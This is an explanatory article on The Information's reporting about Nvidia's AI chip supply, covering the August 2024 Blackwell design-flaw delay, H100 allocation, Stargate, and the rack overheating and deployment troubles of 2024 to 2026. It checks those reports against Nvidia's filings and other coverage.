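# The Information's reporting on Nvidia chip delays, chip supply and the race for computing power

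## The Information, Nvidia and the chip shortage before August 2024

On 2 August 2024 the technology news site The Information reported that a design flaw would delay Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation of AI chips, by three months or more. Reuters' *Delay to Nvidia's new AI chip could affect Microsoft, Google, Meta* (2024) relayed that the three customers had together ordered tens of billions of dollars' worth of the chips.

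Nvidia designs graphics processing units, or GPUs, the chips on which AI developers train and run most large models. The H100, the best-known chip in Nvidia's previous generation, Hopper, was so scarce in 2023 that access to it determined which companies could train a large model. Any delay to its successor was therefore news well beyond the chip industry.

### The site and its sources

Jessica Lessin left The Wall Street Journal to found The Information in 2013. Five years after the launch, the site had 23 reporters and got over 90 percent of its revenue from subscriptions, according to Digiday's *The Information’s Jessica Lessin on five years of subscription journalism*. In 2021 Lessin still owned the whole company, which made a profit on subscriptions at $399 a year (Nieman Lab, 2021). It carried no advertising that year but now offers advertising space to brands.

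Subscribers pay that much for news they can't get elsewhere, and much of it comes from anonymous sources. The August 2024 story is typical. *Nvidia’s upcoming AI chips reportedly face delay of 3 months or more* (Wong, 2024) describes that story's sources as two unidentified people who help produce the chip and its server hardware and, for the claim that Nvidia had warned Microsoft, a Microsoft employee and one other person. Outsiders have little more than such descriptions to help them judge the reporting. A Microsoft employee may well know what Nvidia told Microsoft, but is a poor source on what went wrong in a Taiwanese factory.

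Four journalists matter most on this beat. Anissa Gardizy covers cloud computing, data centers and Nvidia from San Francisco, and came from The Boston Globe, according to her profile at The Information. Amir Efrati, now co-executive editor, helped launch The Information after nine years at the Journal. Qianer Liu and Wayne Ma work from Hong Kong. Liu, formerly of the Financial Times, covers semiconductors and AI in Asia. Ma spent ten years at the Journal and its sister newswire, according to The Information's page *Wayne Ma*. Most of the big buyers of AI chips are on the American west coast and most of the factories are in Asia, so with reporters in both places, The Information can learn of a delay from either buyers or manufacturers.

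The Information also sells data. Gardizy's *Introducing the AI Data Center Database* listed 17 American data centers in seven states, some running and some only planned. It put the cost of the unfinished ones at more than $50 billion, including about $35 billion for Nvidia chips. Palazzolo's companion *AI Chip Database* covers more than 25 startups that hope to compete with Nvidia and had together raised over $10 billion.

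### From an order to a training run

Nvidia owns no chip factories. It sends its designs to TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, which prints the circuits onto silicon wafers layer by layer and cuts each wafer into dies, the bare rectangles of silicon that do the computing. An advanced wafer spends roughly three to four months in the factory. This and the other durations below are industry rules of thumb, not Nvidia's figures. Production can stall because TSMC has no spare capacity, or because yield, the share of chips that work, is low. A design error causes a longer delay, since TSMC must make new masks, the stencils for the circuits, and often start again with fresh wafers.

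The die needs memory close beside it. High-bandwidth memory consists of stacked memory chips, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make it in quantity. Production takes about half a year, so Nvidia has to order well ahead. A memory shortage can delay a chip even when its processor is ready. In a later case, Ma and Liu reported in *Nvidia to Delay New Gaming Chip Due to Memory Chip Shortage* that Nvidia would release no new graphics chip for gamers that year because it lacked memory.

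Packaging joins the processor dies to the memory. In TSMC's process, called CoWoS, the dies and memory stacks sit side by side on a thin layer with wiring fine enough to move data between them very fast. In the CoWoS-S version, that layer is a single sheet of silicon. Blackwell uses CoWoS-L, in which small silicon bridges set into a cheaper material link the parts. It needs the bridges because each Blackwell GPU is two large dies working as one. Neowin's *Nvidia is reportedly delaying one of its upcoming AI GPUs* gives the total as 208 billion transistors. Packaging and testing add a month or two. If a package fails at this stage, the good dies and expensive memory in it are usually lost. In 2023 TSMC had far too few packaging lines for the orders it was getting.

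Other companies then build the computers. According to TechSpot, Nvidia's direct customers use its chips to make circuit boards or whole systems, which they resell to cloud companies and data centers. The H100 was usually sold in an air-cooled server with eight GPUs. Blackwell's flagship, the NVL72, is much harder to make. It is a single rack (a cabinet of servers) that links 72 GPUs so that they work as one machine. *GB200 Hardware Architecture* (Patel, Chu and Tseng, 2024), published two weeks before the August report, describes 18 trays of four GPUs each, nine trays of switches, and 5,184 copper cables connecting them. The rack draws about 120 kilowatts, which produces more heat than air can carry away, so it needs liquid cooling. A dense rack of H100s draws about 40 kilowatts, and a rack of ordinary servers draws 12. Patel and colleagues thought most data centers could not support an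 NVL72, and expected nearly all buyers to start with a version spread over two cabinets that draw 66 kilowatts each.

Assembly takes another month or two if nothing leaks or fails. The cloud company can then install the racks in a matter of weeks if it has a building ready with power and cooling, but otherwise the wait can run to years. Raul Martynek, chief executive of the data center company DataBank, told The Information that Nvidia would not ship GPUs to customers who could not certify that they had room for them, according to Hargreaves Lansdown's *Nvidia is throwing its weight around*. Once the racks are installed, the AI developer gets access to the machines, weeds out the faulty ones and starts training.

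In total, it takes about six to nine months to get from a blank wafer to the first day of a training run, if the buyer's building is ready and its order is at the front of the queue. Few orders were at the front in the spring of 2023. Nvidia was running two to three months behind on new orders, according to eMarketer's *Big cloud server shortage could slow generative AI's breakneck pace*, which drew on The Information's reporting.

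### Who got the H100s

Even at the H100's high price, customers wanted more chips than Nvidia could supply, so Nvidia and the cloud companies had to decide who got them first. The industry calls this allocation. Nvidia divided its chips among the cloud companies, and each cloud company divided its servers between its own staff and the AI developers who rented them.

The Information's early stories on the shortage were about cloud companies. In March 2023, just before Microsoft added GPT-4 to its Office programs, three current employees told The Information that Microsoft was rationing hardware among its internal teams to keep enough for Office and the Bing chatbot. Soon afterwards, The Information reported that Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft, Google and Oracle were all limiting what customers could rent, and that some customers had waited months. The shortage was partly due to bad forecasting,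 as some cloud companies had ordered too late, according to the summary in *AI Startups Face Compute Shortage*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Google, which also designs its own AI chips, said it could meet nearly all its customers' demand.

By the summer attention had moved to how Nvidia allocated its chips. Gardizy wrote in The Information about the company's "new kingmaking abilities" and reported that it was supplying H100s to three young cloud companies, CoreWeave, Lambda Labs and Crusoe Energy, when the largest cloud providers could not get enough. She attributed this to Microsoft, Google and Amazon developing AI chips to reduce their dependence on Nvidia. The Information noted that the startups had no such ambitions. Sumability's *In an Unusual Move, Nvidia Wants to Know Its Customers’ Customers* (2023), a digest of another story in The Information, says Nvidia also asked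 the small cloud companies who their customers were, which would have let it favor particular AI startups.

The effect on CoreWeave was large. Two people with direct knowledge told The Information that CoreWeave's revenue was running at more than $600 million a year, up from about $25 million in 2022. The company's prospectus, filed in 2025 when it went public, gave revenue of $16 million for 2022, $229 million for 2023 and $1.9 billion for 2024. The Information's 2022 figure was therefore more than 50% too high, but $600 million is believable for a company growing that fast if it is read as an annualized rate rather than a full year's revenue. Nvidia and CoreWeave stayed close, and in September 2025 Nvidia agreed to buy up to $6.3 billion of CoreWeave's unused capacity over seven years, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon and Google tip off Jensen Huang before announcing AI chips*.

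It is harder to establish whether Nvidia was punishing its biggest customers. Groq, a rival chipmaker, said in early 2024 that buyers hid their dealings with other suppliers for fear that Nvidia would delay their shipments. Nvidia said it tried to allocate supply fairly. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's AI customers are scared to be seen courting other AI chipmakers* reports both statements. Groq had an obvious interest in making the accusation. Buyers' readiness could also explain some of the pattern. A seller that ships only to buyers with space and power ready will favor any small company that has them, and its list of deliveries would look much the same as if it were punishing big customers.

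Nvidia more clearly used scarcity as leverage in its negotiations over cloud services. In 2022 it proposed leasing servers inside the cloud companies' data centers and renting them to AI developers under its own name. The talks dragged on until ChatGPT set off the rush for chips and the H100 was about to appear. Microsoft, Google and Oracle then agreed and AWS refused, The Information reported in September 2023, citing one person with direct knowledge. The cloud companies lost no rent, as The Decoder pointed out, because Nvidia paid for the servers, but they gave up those customers to Nvidia. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at Bernstein, thought Amazon's refusal made sense for that reason.

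AWS agreed that November to host the service. Gardizy later reported in *Nvidia Muscles Into GPU Cloud Market, Rankling New Rivals* that Nvidia had opened a marketplace for rented GPUs, which put it in competition with CoreWeave and the other small clouds it had helped. Nvidia then seems to have reconsidered the whole venture, since a subsequent headline at The Information described it as restructuring its cloud team after "retreating" from competition with AWS.

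Some people in the industry thought the shortage was exaggerated. Gennady Pekhimenko, who ran a startup called CentML, told The Information that founders had enough chips but did not know how to use them efficiently. The Information noted that his company sold software for that purpose. Reliable figures were also scarce. VentureBeat's *Nvidia GPU shortage is top gossip of Silicon Valley* quoted a widely shared blog post's guess that OpenAI might want 50,000 H100s and Meta "maybe 25k". At the end of the year, The Information published a research firm's estimate of H100 shipments by customer, but its reporter said only that industry experts found it "directionally accurate".

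### Stargate, and OpenAI's search for other chips

On 29 March 2024 Gardizy and Efrati reported in The Information that Microsoft and OpenAI were planning a supercomputer with millions of AI chips, which executives called Stargate. It could cost up to $100 billion, about 100 times as much as some of the biggest data centers then running, and Microsoft would probably pay. Three people involved in the private discussions described the plan. The cost estimate came from one person who had spoken to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and another who had seen some of Microsoft's early estimates. Stargate was due to launch in 2028, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, OpenAI plan $100 billion data-center project, media report says* (2024). DBTA's *Microsoft and OpenAI Reportedly Working on $100 Billion Data Center Project* adds that Stargate was to be the last of five phases and that Microsoft was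 already working on a smaller fourth.

OpenAI kept the Stargate name and the ambition but changed the arrangement. In January 2025 it announced Stargate as a venture with the Japanese investor SoftBank and the software company Oracle, and Microsoft was no longer paying for it. The plan had also become a group of sites in Texas, New Mexico, Ohio and elsewhere. Sherwood News' *Clash of the titans* lists it at $500 billion over four years, with 5.5 gigawatts of power and 2 million GPUs. Microsoft meanwhile went ahead with its own complex, Fairwater, which Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* projects will cost more than $100 billion when complete. That sum had looked fantastic in March 2024 but turned out to be a fair guess at the price of one very large site. The story was right about what the companies wanted and how much they were prepared to spend, but it was a much less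 useful guide to who would build what.

The Information did better with a smaller story. In July 2024 it reported that OpenAI was in talks with the chip company Broadcom. The two companies announced a deal fifteen months later, in October 2025, and that day The Information reminded readers of its earlier report. By August 2026 OpenAI had the first chip of its own design, called Jalapeño.

### Nvidia's schedule for Blackwell

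Nvidia announced Blackwell in March 2024 and promised products later that year. In May, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that Blackwell was in full production, that cloud companies would have it by the end of the year, and that demand for both Blackwell and Hopper would continue to exceed supply. *Nvidia chip delays risk eroding its AI edge* (Wu and King, 2024) quotes him as telling analysts, "We will see a lot of Blackwell revenue this year."

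He also said on that call that shipments would begin in Nvidia's second fiscal quarter, which ended in July, and increase in the third. He expected customers to have data centers running in the fourth, between November 2024 and January 2025. According to Semafor's *Nvidia AI chips face production delay* (2024), The Information reported a later original start date for shipments, in October. That date may refer to large deliveries rather than the first ones.

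A chip can be in "full production" months before any customer has a working machine. Based on the rough durations given earlier, chips from a wafer that TSMC started in May would be used in a training run some time between November and February. Huang's dates were possible, but only if the chip, its new packaging and a rack that nobody had yet built in quantity all worked more or less the first time.

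## The August 2024 report of a flaw in Blackwell, and how it held up

Liu and Gardizy published their story on a Friday evening. Its main claims came from the two production sources, who told The Information that Blackwell would be delayed by three months or more. *Why the Blackwell delay?*, a thread on the Motley Fool's investor forum, quotes their account at length. According to this account, TSMC's engineers had found the problem in the preceding weeks, while preparing for mass production. It lowered the yield and involved a die that connects the two Blackwell GPUs in a GB200, a module that also contains one of Nvidia's general-purpose processors. Nvidia was changing the design and would need a new test run at TSMC before mass production could begin.

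Mass production therefore moved from the third quarter of 2024 to the fourth. If nothing else went wrong, servers would ship in bulk in the quarters after that. Wong describes this schedule as meaning no big shipments before the first quarter of 2025.

According to Reuters, the two people who described Nvidia's warning to Microsoft said it had come that week and that another major cloud company had also received one. Someone who had spoken with Nvidia said the company might make a version with only one Blackwell GPU, which would avoid the faulty part and ship sooner. Two TSMC employees said TSMC rarely halts production of such a prominent product so close to launch. SiliconANGLE's *Design flaw discovery set to delay launch of Nvidia’s new Blackwell GPUs* (2024) quotes The Information's sources as calling the discovery "unusually late". TSMC had cleared machines for the GB200 and would have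 to leave them idle until Nvidia fixed the design.

The report was well sourced by journalistic standards, but none of its sources could have known how long the repair would take, because TSMC had not yet done the new test run.

### The orders

According to Data Center Dynamics, the article also reported that Google had ordered more than 400,000 GB200s for well over $10 billion and that Meta had placed an order worth about $10 billion. It reported that Microsoft expected to have 55,000 to 65,000 GB200 GPUs ready for OpenAI by the first quarter of 2025. Bisnow's *Nvidia Chip Delay Could Slow Big Tech’s AI Data Center Push* adds that Microsoft had recently raised its order by 20%, and that the date for OpenAI's machines had slipped from January to early spring. Bisnow treats 65,000 as Microsoft's entire order. This is probably a misreading, because it would make Microsoft a much smaller customer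 than Google.

Google's figure is ambiguous because people use "GB200" both for the module and for a single GPU in it, so the order could be for 400,000 GPUs or 800,000. Prices suggest the lower number. SiliconANGLE puts a complete rack at more than $3 million, or about $42,000 per GPU if the rack holds 72. At that price, 400,000 GPUs would cost about $17 billion and 800,000 about $33 billion. The lower total is closer to The Information's estimate of "more than $10 billion", which included server hardware.

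None of the buyers confirmed these figures. Microsoft, Google, AWS and Meta declined to comment to The Information, and TSMC did not respond, according to Wong.

### Nvidia's reply and the share price

Nvidia's spokesperson did not deny a flaw or a delay. In an emailed reply printed by Reuters, the spokesperson repeated that demand for Hopper was very strong, that "broad Blackwell sampling has started" and that production was "on track to ramp in the second half". Sampling means giving customers early chips to test their own systems, and ramping means raising output to full volume.

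Nvidia's shares fell 6.4% the following Monday. Wu and King point out that technology shares were falling that day, so the report can't account for all of the drop. The Information had also reported, a day before the Blackwell story, that US antitrust officials were looking into complaints about Nvidia. Still, shares in its rival AMD rose 1.8% in the same falling market, which suggests that some investors took the delay seriously.

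### What was hard about the package

Two days after the article, the chip research firm SemiAnalysis published a much more technical account, *Nvidia's Blackwell Reworked* (Patel, Chu and Nishball, 2024). It traced the trouble to CoWoS-L, the newer version of TSMC's packaging process. Blackwell was the first product to use CoWoS-L in high volume.

In the older CoWoS-S, the layer under the dies and memory, called an interposer, is all silicon. A larger chip needs a larger interposer, and large sheets of silicon are expensive and hard to handle because thin silicon is brittle. Chipmaking machines can print only a limited area in one exposure, so TSMC has to stitch several exposures together to cover a large sheet. For AMD's MI300 chip, it had reached about 3.5 times the area of one exposure, which Patel and colleagues regard as the practical limit.

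An interposer made of organic material, like that of a circuit board, is less brittle than a silicon one, but its wiring can't carry as much data. CoWoS-L therefore uses silicon only for the bridges, which carry the heaviest traffic. In Blackwell, the bridges between the two processor dies must carry 10 terabytes per second, so TSMC has to place them very accurately.

Silicon expands very little when heated, and organic material expands considerably more. CoWoS-L bonds the two together, so the package can bend as it heats up, much as a strip made of two metals curls. Bending strains the tiny solder joints between the layers and can pull them out of line.

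Patel and colleagues then reported rumors that Nvidia had to redesign the bridges and that it was also redesigning the top few layers of metal wiring on the GPU die, along with the contacts that connect the die to the package. They considered this a primary cause of the several-month delay.

Patel and colleagues' account helps explain an odd detail in The Information's. The two GPUs in a GB200 are separate packages on a circuit board, and the bridges are inside each GPU, where they join its two dies. Liu and Gardizy, or their sources, had probably confused GPUs with dies. If so, the "one-GPU" chip that Nvidia was considering was really a one-die chip. Patel and colleagues described such a chip, the B200A, which had four stacks of memory, few enough for TSMC to package it with CoWoS-S.

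TSMC also had too few CoWoS-L lines, a shortage separate from the design flaw. It had spent two years adding CoWoS-S capacity, most of it for Nvidia, and Nvidia was now moving its orders to the new process. TSMC was building a new plant for CoWoS-L and converting lines at an old one, so output would rise unevenly. Nvidia and TSMC had been aiming for more than a million chips a quarter. Patel and colleagues concluded that the problems would reduce the number of chips more than they would delay the first shipments. They expected Nvidia to use nearly all its CoWoS-L supply for the big GB200 racks and to offer the B200A to customers who wanted smaller, air-cooled servers.

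SemiAnalysis says it covered the effect on Nvidia's volumes and revenue for paying clients on 22 July, eleven days before The Information's article. It is the only source for that date. If the date is right, some investors knew of the problem before the public did, and SemiAnalysis can't have copied its estimate from the article.

On 6 August, Bloomberg's Wu and King gave a different account, which did not mention a flaw in a die. They described two separate snags, which they credited The Information with reporting first. Nvidia was reworking one version of Blackwell to fit better into data centers built for the H100, a fairly small part of the market. The product that combines a GPU with a processor would not be available in large numbers as soon as Nvidia had hoped, because of problems with "supporting technology".

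These accounts may agree more than they seem to. SemiAnalysis expected the B200A to go into air-cooled servers like the H100's, so Bloomberg's reworked version could well be the same product. The phrase "supporting technology" is vague enough to include packaging. Bloomberg's sources still made the problem sound less serious, and Matt Ramsay, an analyst at TD Cowen, thought a delay of some weeks would probably not affect Nvidia's growth.

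### What Nvidia admitted

Nvidia confirmed part of the story on 28 August, when it published its results for the quarter ended 28 July. Colette Kress, its chief financial officer, wrote in a commentary included in Nvidia's *Form 8-K* (2024) that the company had changed "the Blackwell GPU mask to improve production yield". The Information had described poor yield, and changing a mask means changing the design.

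Kress also reported that Nvidia's gross margin had fallen from 78.4% to 75.1% in one quarter, mainly because of provisions for "low-yielding Blackwell material" and a higher share of new products. The Next Platform's *Nvidia Says "Blackwell" GPU Issues Are Fixed, Ramp Starts In Fiscal Q4* gives the total writedown as $908 million, or about 3% of the quarter's revenue, most of it for failed Blackwell parts. Nvidia charged it to a quarter that ended five days before The Information's story, so TSMC must already have made a good deal of Blackwell silicon by then. Huang's claim in May that Blackwell was in full production is also easier to understand if, as seems probable, the factories were running but too few of the chips worked.

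Nvidia repeated the admission in its quarterly report to the Securities and Exchange Commission, citing the problem as an example of the risks of launching products faster and warning that it might continue to reduce margins. The report is stronger evidence than an email from a spokesperson because a company can be sued over false statements in it.

On the call with analysts that day, Huang said the mask change was complete and that "There were no functional changes necessary". He had been asked about packaging and other problems, but in the answer that The Next Platform quotes, he spoke about the mask and the samples. He had not ruled out a packaging problem, and reports of one continued, so The Next Platform went too far in concluding that his answer settled the matter. It reasoned that hiding further trouble would have angered investors and the regulator. Nvidia's shares fell nearly 7%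 after the results, even though revenue had more than doubled in a year (Oreskovic, 2024, *Nvidia blows past expectations with record Q2 earnings but shares fall*).

Huang was blunter in Copenhagen that October. "It was functional, but the design flaw caused the yield to be low," he told reporters, and he said the flaw was "100% Nvidia's fault" (Gronholt-Pedersen and Mukherjee, 2024, *Nvidia's design flaw with Blackwell AI chips now fixed, CEO says*). He dismissed reports of tension with TSMC as "fake news" and praised its help in restoring production. Huang had good reason to be generous to TSMC, because Nvidia depends on it for its most advanced chips. But he had no obvious reason to invent a flaw in his own product, so the design error itself is beyond reasonable doubt.

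The flaw's exact location is less certain. Nvidia referred to the mask for the GPU, which fits the rumor about the top metal layers better than the one about the bridges. TrendForce's *NVIDIA's Blackwell Overcomes Delays, as GB200 Reportedly Sets for December Mass Production* relays a similar account from Taiwan's Commercial Times, whose sources said Nvidia had changed six mask layers to fix instability in the metal wiring.

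That would explain why the repair was so quick. A factory builds a chip's transistors first, then adds the wiring on top. If only the upper wiring is wrong, TSMC can keep the transistor design and may be able to finish partly made wafers with the new masks instead of starting fresh ones. However, the Commercial Times was not reliable on everything, since it also expected Nvidia to package that year's GB200s with CoWoS-S, although Blackwell's two dies depend on the bridges in CoWoS-L.

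All the evidence that the chip packages warped comes from outside Nvidia. Culpium's *Nvidia's Blackwell Back on Track. Servers Ship in December*, by the Taipei-based journalist Tim Culpan, also blames CoWoS-L and names warping as a key challenge, but it refers readers to SemiAnalysis for the details, so it is not fully independent. Packaging trouble is likely, given how new the process was. It is still unknown how much of the delay came from packaging and how much from the faulty wiring.

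### How late Blackwell was

The estimates of the delay differ partly because some people gave dates for the first deliveries and others for large volumes, while Nvidia used its own financial quarters.

| Who gave the dates, and when | First deliveries | Large volumes |
|---|---|---|
| Huang, May 2024 | Quarter ending July 2024 | Growing in the quarter ending October 2024 |
| The Information, August 2024 | No date | First quarter of 2025, instead of the fourth quarter of 2024 |
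| Patel and colleagues, August 2024 | First Blackwell GPUs in the fourth quarter of 2024, GB200 in the first quarter of 2025 | Below plan through the first half of 2025 |
| Nvidia, August 2024 | Samples in the quarter ending July 2024 | Growing from the quarter ending January 2025 |
| Culpium, September 2024 | GB200 racks in early December 2024, instead of early November | Early December 2024 |

CRN's *Nvidia Delays Next-Gen Blackwell GPUs Due To Design Issues* gives SemiAnalysis's dates for the first deliveries and reports that each had slipped by one quarter.

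Nvidia's own dates support The Information's report. Between May and August, Nvidia moved the expected start of Blackwell's growth back by one quarter, though it never called this a delay.

The spokesperson's statement that production was "on track to ramp in the second half" was nevertheless true, though it misled anyone who took it as a denial. Production that began to grow in November or December would meet that promise, whether the second half meant the calendar year or Nvidia's financial year, which ended in late January. The spokesperson was talking about when TSMC's output would rise, while The Information was mostly talking about when customers would get large numbers of machines, which was several steps later in the supply chain. The spokesperson also used a loose target and did not mention the tighter schedule that Huang had given in May.

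Culpan's report is the best evidence that The Information's sources were too gloomy. His sources said that Nvidia had planned to deliver the first NVL72 racks in early November, that the flaw had pushed this back to January, and that a quick repair had brought it forward to the first week of December, for a final delay of about one month. A smaller rack with 36 GPUs was delayed by more than two months, but few customers had ordered it. Culpan was writing in September, so his report was also a forecast, but TechTarget's *Nvidia reports strong Q4, prepares for new AI GPUs* dates Blackwell's release to early December.

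Blackwell sales then grew faster than Nvidia had predicted. In August, the company expected "several billion dollars" of Blackwell revenue in the quarter ending in January. Actual revenue was $11.0 billion, the fastest start for any product in Nvidia's history, according to its *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2025 Results*. Large cloud companies were the main buyers. Blackwell made up less than a third of Nvidia's $35.6 billion in data center revenue that quarter, and most of the rest came from Hopper and networking equipment.

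The Information may still have been right about large shipments despite that $11.0 billion, since Nvidia could have sold many chips by late January while most of the racks arrived later. Nvidia's direct customers include server makers, so it can record a sale when its chips reach a factory in Taiwan, well before a finished rack reaches a data center. The total also covers all Blackwell products, with no separate figure for GB200s.

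The figure gives a rough idea of volume. SiliconANGLE reported a price of up to $70,000 for a GB200 with two GPUs. At that price, $11 billion would buy a little over 300,000 GPUs, or more if customers paid less. This is far below the million chips a quarter that Nvidia and TSMC were reportedly aiming for, although Patel and colleagues did not give a date for that target. The estimate fits their view that the flaw and the shortage of packaging lines would reduce volumes more than they would delay the first deliveries.

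The Information was right about the flaw, its effect on yield and the need to change the design. The three-month delay it reported was about right for large volumes but too long for the first racks. Nvidia has not confirmed that it warned Microsoft that week or that TSMC found the flaw, though both are plausible. Nvidia's August results don't mention a single-die version of the chip.

The order figures are also unconfirmed, and Nvidia could not have filled the orders quickly. Google's and Meta's orders alone were worth at least $20 billion, nearly twice Nvidia's Blackwell revenue for the whole quarter. The 55,000 to 65,000 GPUs Microsoft wanted for OpenAI were a smaller request, at most about a fifth of what Nvidia had probably sold by the end of January. Even so, The Information reported in 2026 that OpenAI and Meta had struggled for much of 2025 to make their Blackwell servers run reliably.

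## Server racks, cut orders and who got the chips, November 2024 to 2026

TSMC had repaired the chip by the autumn of 2024, but on 17 November The Information reported that Blackwell GPUs overheated when Nvidia connected them in its racks, and that Nvidia had asked suppliers to change the racks' design several times in recent months. Liu and Gardizy had better sources than in August, including Nvidia employees working on the problem, and they also cited several customers and suppliers.

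The heat made the servers slower and less reliable, and the smaller 36-GPU rack had similar trouble, according to Data Center Dynamics. Many customers expecting racks in the first half of 2025 worried that they would come late, although Nvidia had announced no new delay.

### Why the racks overheated

Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat. An NVL72 cabinet holds 72 GPUs and uses 120 kilowatts, or about 1.7 kilowatts for each GPU and its share of the processors and switches. That is roughly as much as a hair dryer running at full power day and night. Spreading the GPUs out would make them easier to cool, but copper cables can carry signals at the required speed for only a couple of meters.

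Data Center Dynamics reports that the coolant enters at 45°C and leaves at 65°C. If the coolant is water, that 20-degree rise means about 1.4 liters must flow through the rack every second to remove 120 kilowatts. Air would have to flow at about five cubic meters per second, some 3,500 times the volume, which is why Nvidia gave up on fans for this rack. Jacobs puts the draw at up to 132 kilowatts in *Nvidia's data center customers are postponing Blackwell chip orders due to overheating*, which would need 10% more coolant.

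The coolant also has to reach every GPU evenly. A partly blocked hose, or a metal plate that sits badly on a chip, leaves one GPU hotter than the others. That GPU then slows down to prevent damage, and because the 72 GPUs work as one machine, the rest often have to wait for it.

Nvidia declined to tell The Information whether the rack design was finished. A spokesperson told Reuters that "the engineering iterations are normal and expected" (Kaur, *New Nvidia AI chips overheating in servers, the Information reports*). Most new hardware goes through such iterations, and the statement does not contradict the report. Jacobs notes that Huang went further and denied that the racks were overheating.

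The best objection came from Michael Dell, whose company was already delivering NVL72s to CoreWeave. Nvidia therefore had a version it was willing to ship, a few weeks before the December date Culpan had forecast. But Dell did not disclose how many racks had been delivered, and a first delivery to one eager customer is weak evidence about how thousands of racks would run under full load.

### Cut orders and a request for older chips

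In mid-January 2025 The Information reported that the first racks to reach customers were overheating and had glitches in the connections between chips, and that these defects were delaying customers' data centers. Liu and Gardizy agreed with Nvidia that such defects were not unusual in a new type of chip.

Microsoft, AWS, Google and Meta cut back their orders for Nvidia's GB200 racks, according to TrendForce's *NVIDIA GB200 Racks Reportedly Overheat, Major Clients Cut Orders* (2025), which relays The Information's report via Reuters. Some of these customers had ordered $10 billion worth or more. Some chose to wait for a revised rack, and others considered buying older chips. Microsoft had planned to put at least 50,000 Blackwell chips in one of its Phoenix data centers, but OpenAI asked it for Hopper chips instead.

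Fifty thousand GPUs would fill about 700 racks and draw more than 80 megawatts. They would make up most of the 55,000 to 65,000 GPUs Microsoft had expected to have ready for OpenAI by early 2025, so Microsoft probably planned to put that cluster in Phoenix.

OpenAI's request made sense even though Hopper is slower. If a Blackwell GPU trains twice as fast as a Hopper GPU but starts six months later, the Hopper GPU will have done more total work throughout its first year. A developer with a model to train that spring would therefore choose Hopper.

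None of the four buyers confirmed the cuts. Nvidia and Amazon declined to comment, according to Jacobs. Nvidia's shares fell about 4% in early trading, but its later sales show no sign of lost orders. Blackwell's record first quarter ended that month, and Nvidia's total revenue reached $57.0 billion in the quarter ending in October 2025.

Those sales are consistent with the report. Joseph Moore, an analyst at Morgan Stanley, had written in October 2024 that Blackwell was sold out for the next 12 months, so if one customer gave up its place in the queue, Nvidia could sell the rack to the next one and its revenue would look the same. Huang acknowledged in February 2025 that the first Blackwell chips had run into difficulties, according to an article on the trading platform Webull. The faults are therefore well supported. The cuts are plausible, but The Information is the only source for them,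 and some may have been postponements.

### Delivered chips that customers could not use

In early February 2026 Liu, Gardizy and Ma reported in The Information that OpenAI, Meta and their cloud providers had struggled for much of 2025 to set up Blackwell systems and run them reliably. Customers had usually put earlier Nvidia chips to work within a few weeks of receiving them. The sources were two Nvidia employees who dealt with OpenAI and other large customers, and a Meta employee who had managed the problems. All three were well placed to know, though none worked at OpenAI.

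Deep News' *NVIDIA Overcomes Deployment Hurdles with Key Clients for Blackwell AI Chips*, dated 8 February, gives a longer account. It does not credit The Information, but it is evidently a translated retelling of the same article, since it opens the same way and cites the same three people. It attributes most of the problems to the link between the 72 GPUs. Nvidia's earlier servers joined only eight, so a fault affected fewer chips. In the new racks, one failed chip could crash or interrupt a cluster of thousands.

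Developers regularly save a copy of the half-trained model, called a checkpoint. After a crash, they go back to the last checkpoint and lose any training done since. Three people who had been through such failures said a restart could cost anywhere from thousands to millions of dollars. The upper figure is plausible, because at an assumed rent of $3 per GPU per hour, 50,000 GPUs cost $150,000 an hour, so a crash that wastes seven hours costs about $1 million.

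Nvidia gave some customers refunds and discounts, and took back servers from others. It let some cloud companies pay based on how much they used the chips. Employees at several of these companies thought Nvidia had delivered the racks before it had finished debugging them. A former Nvidia executive defended the early release as typical of Huang, who would rather push the technology than play it safe.

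Despite the problems, Elon Musk's company xAI had about 100,000 of the chips running in Memphis by October 2025. By then Nvidia had brought out an improved version, the GB300, with better cooling and connectors. A Meta employee said engineers found it much easier to link together. OpenAI and others changed outstanding orders to get more GB300s, which fits the January 2025 report that some customers preferred to wait for a revised rack.

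In February 2026, Sachin Katti, an infrastructure executive at OpenAI, replied that the work with Nvidia was going to plan and that OpenAI was using every Nvidia chip available to it. He was describing the current situation, so he did not contradict an account of the year before. The same week, OpenAI announced GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it had trained on the 72-GPU racks.

A chip can therefore ship months before anyone uses it. Nvidia has usually recorded the sale long before that wait ends, but the cloud company earns nothing until a developer has accepted the working machines and started paying for them.

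In October 2025 Gardizy, Ramaswamy and Weinberg reported in The Information on internal Oracle documents that showed how hard it was to make money from renting out Nvidia chips. Oracle's executives had just told investors to expect $381 billion in revenue over five fiscal years from renting servers to OpenAI and other developers. According to Deep News, Oracle lost nearly $100 million on Blackwell rentals in the three months to August 2025, mainly because customers began paying rent long after it had finished the servers. In an internal presentation, Oracle blamed problems at OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, and customers' slowness in accepting the machines. Oracle later told investors that it expected eventual gross margins of 30% to 40%.

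Even a cluster in full operation does not use all its chips. In October 2026, more than 11% of the accelerators in Prometheus, Meta's giant cluster in Ohio, had failed or were idle spares, according to ServerNews' *Десятки тысяч ускорителей NVIDIA простаивают в суперкластере Meta, ожидая отказа рабочих чипов* (2026), which relays figures Meta gave to The Register. Most of them are idle by design, because a run can continue quickly if a replacement is already in place.

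International Business Times' *Microsoft Is Significantly Behind Its Own Targets For AI Chip Deployment* (2026) cites Microsoft sources as saying that the company's total number of chips had barely changed in a year, even though it was spending billions on data centers. Its computing power may still have grown, since each new GPU does the work of several old ones.

### How developers divided the supply

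In 2023 The Information wrote mostly about which cloud companies Nvidia favored. From 2025 its stories on chip allocation focused more on which developers could commit the most money, and how early.

OpenAI committed the most. In September 2025 The Information put its computing costs at $350 billion, and a week later Muppidi reported that OpenAI would spend $100 billion on backup servers. OpenAI had run short of computing capacity that March, when a new ChatGPT image feature became so popular that the company had to limit use temporarily. Spare servers would help with such surges and with research. They would also take up capacity that other developers might have rented.

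Three days after Muppidi's story, Nvidia and OpenAI announced a letter of intent for data centers with "millions" of Nvidia chips. Gardizy noted that the plan was more than twice the size of OpenAI's 4.5-gigawatt deal with Oracle. The headline on Martin Peers's column was "Nvidia Pays OpenAI to Buy Its Chips". Nvidia could now favor a developer by financing it as well as by supplying its chips sooner.

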